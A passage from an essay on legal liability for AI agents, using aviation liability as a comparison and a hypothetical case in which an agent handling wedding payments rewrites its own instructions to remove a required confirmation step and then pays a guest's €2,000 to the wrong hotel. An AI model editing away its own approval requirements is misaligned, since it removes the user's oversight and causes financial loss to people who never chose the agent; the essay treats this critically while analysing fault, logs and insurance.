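Manufacturers' liability may have made flying more dangerous in another way. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame this rise for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft, which left owners flying older ones, and estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt aircraft, which have more accidents. Liability was probably not the only reason sales collapsed, but if it made well-tested AI agents expensive or hard to get, users might likewise keep old versions or assemble their own.

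Users who expected to pay for an agent's mistakes might refuse to give it access to payments, much as aircraft owners responded to liability by giving up flying at night. But there are good reasons to doubt that ending developers' liability would make agents safer overall.

The main difference between aircraft and AI agents is that agent developers can still change what they have released. A manufacturer could do little about an aircraft from 1970, but a software project can send a safer default to its users next week. Ending the project's liability would remove one of its reasons to do so. The experiment can't measure that effect because it held manufacturers' safety work fixed.

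Pilots also have training, know that night flights are riskier, and may die if they make a mistake. Most agent users can't tell which line in an instruction file is dangerous, and the money at risk may belong to a stranger who can't take more care because they don't know the agent exists.

### A deposit that went to the wrong hotel

Suppose that in March 2027 a wedding planner in Ireland uses an OpenClaw agent to collect guests' payments and pass them on to hotels. A guest the planner has never met sends €2,000 for rooms.

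1. On 1 March, the agent installs a skill that matches hotels to bank accounts.
2. On 4 March, after ten successful payments, it rewrites its instructions. They used to tell it to confirm every new account with the planner. Now it has to ask only if the skill finds no match.
3. On 9 March, the skill confuses two hotels with the same name, and the agent sends the guest's €2,000 to the wrong one.

The software project would argue that it gives its program away, that the planner chose to connect a bank account, and that the planner could have required approval for changes. The skill's author would argue that the skill only suggests a match and comes with instructions for users to confirm any new account. The model's developer would argue that the model followed the instructions it was given.

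The planner would reply that those instructions had originally required confirmation. The agent, which the project had designed to update its own instructions, removed that requirement without asking. The planner had also never heard of the skill.

Neither EU law would settle this. Passing on hotel payments isn't normally a high-risk use, so Article 25 wouldn't make anyone a new provider. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't cover the guest's loss because it is purely financial. The guest would have to rely on national law. The simplest remedy would be to get the money back from the wrong hotel, which normally has no right to keep it. If that failed, the guest would probably claim against the planner, who accepted the money and was supposed to pass it on. The planner could then try to recover it from the others, but might have to prove that one of them was careless.

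An American guest would face similar questions, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. If the SAFE AI Act became law as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the guest might have a claim against the model's developer, since nobody intended the payment to go to the wrong hotel.

A reliable change log would settle several of the disputed facts:

| What the log might show | Whose case it would help |
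|---|---|
| The planner, not the agent, installed the skill | The software project |
| The agent had edited the skill since installing it | The skill's author |
| The planner wrote or approved the new instruction | The software project and the skill's author |
| The planner received no notice of the change | The planner |
| The planner had ignored an update that would have prevented it | The software project |

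The log would show that the instruction changed before the payment, but not that the change caused it. An expert could test this by giving copies of the agent the same booking 100 times with each version of the instructions. If the agent asked for confirmation 95 times with the old version and 4 times with the new one, the edit almost certainly caused the payment. The court would still have to decide whether a reasonable planner would have noticed and understood the edit. It would also have to trust the log, so neither the planner nor the agent should be able to alter it.

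If the log confirms the planner's account, the software project should pay for the loss because it could have prevented it most easily. The project could have protected every user at once by stopping agents from removing their own instruction to ask about payments, while the planner would have had to reread the instructions after every session. If the planner deleted that instruction to save time, the planner should pay instead.

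The guest may struggle to collect from the project, which gives its software away and may have little money, or from the skill's author, who may be an anonymous volunteer. Planners who handle other people's money could be required to carry insurance, so that the guest gets paid whoever was at fault. Insurers could charge less for agents that can't change their own payment rules, which would give planners a reason to choose those agents and software projects a reason to offer them.
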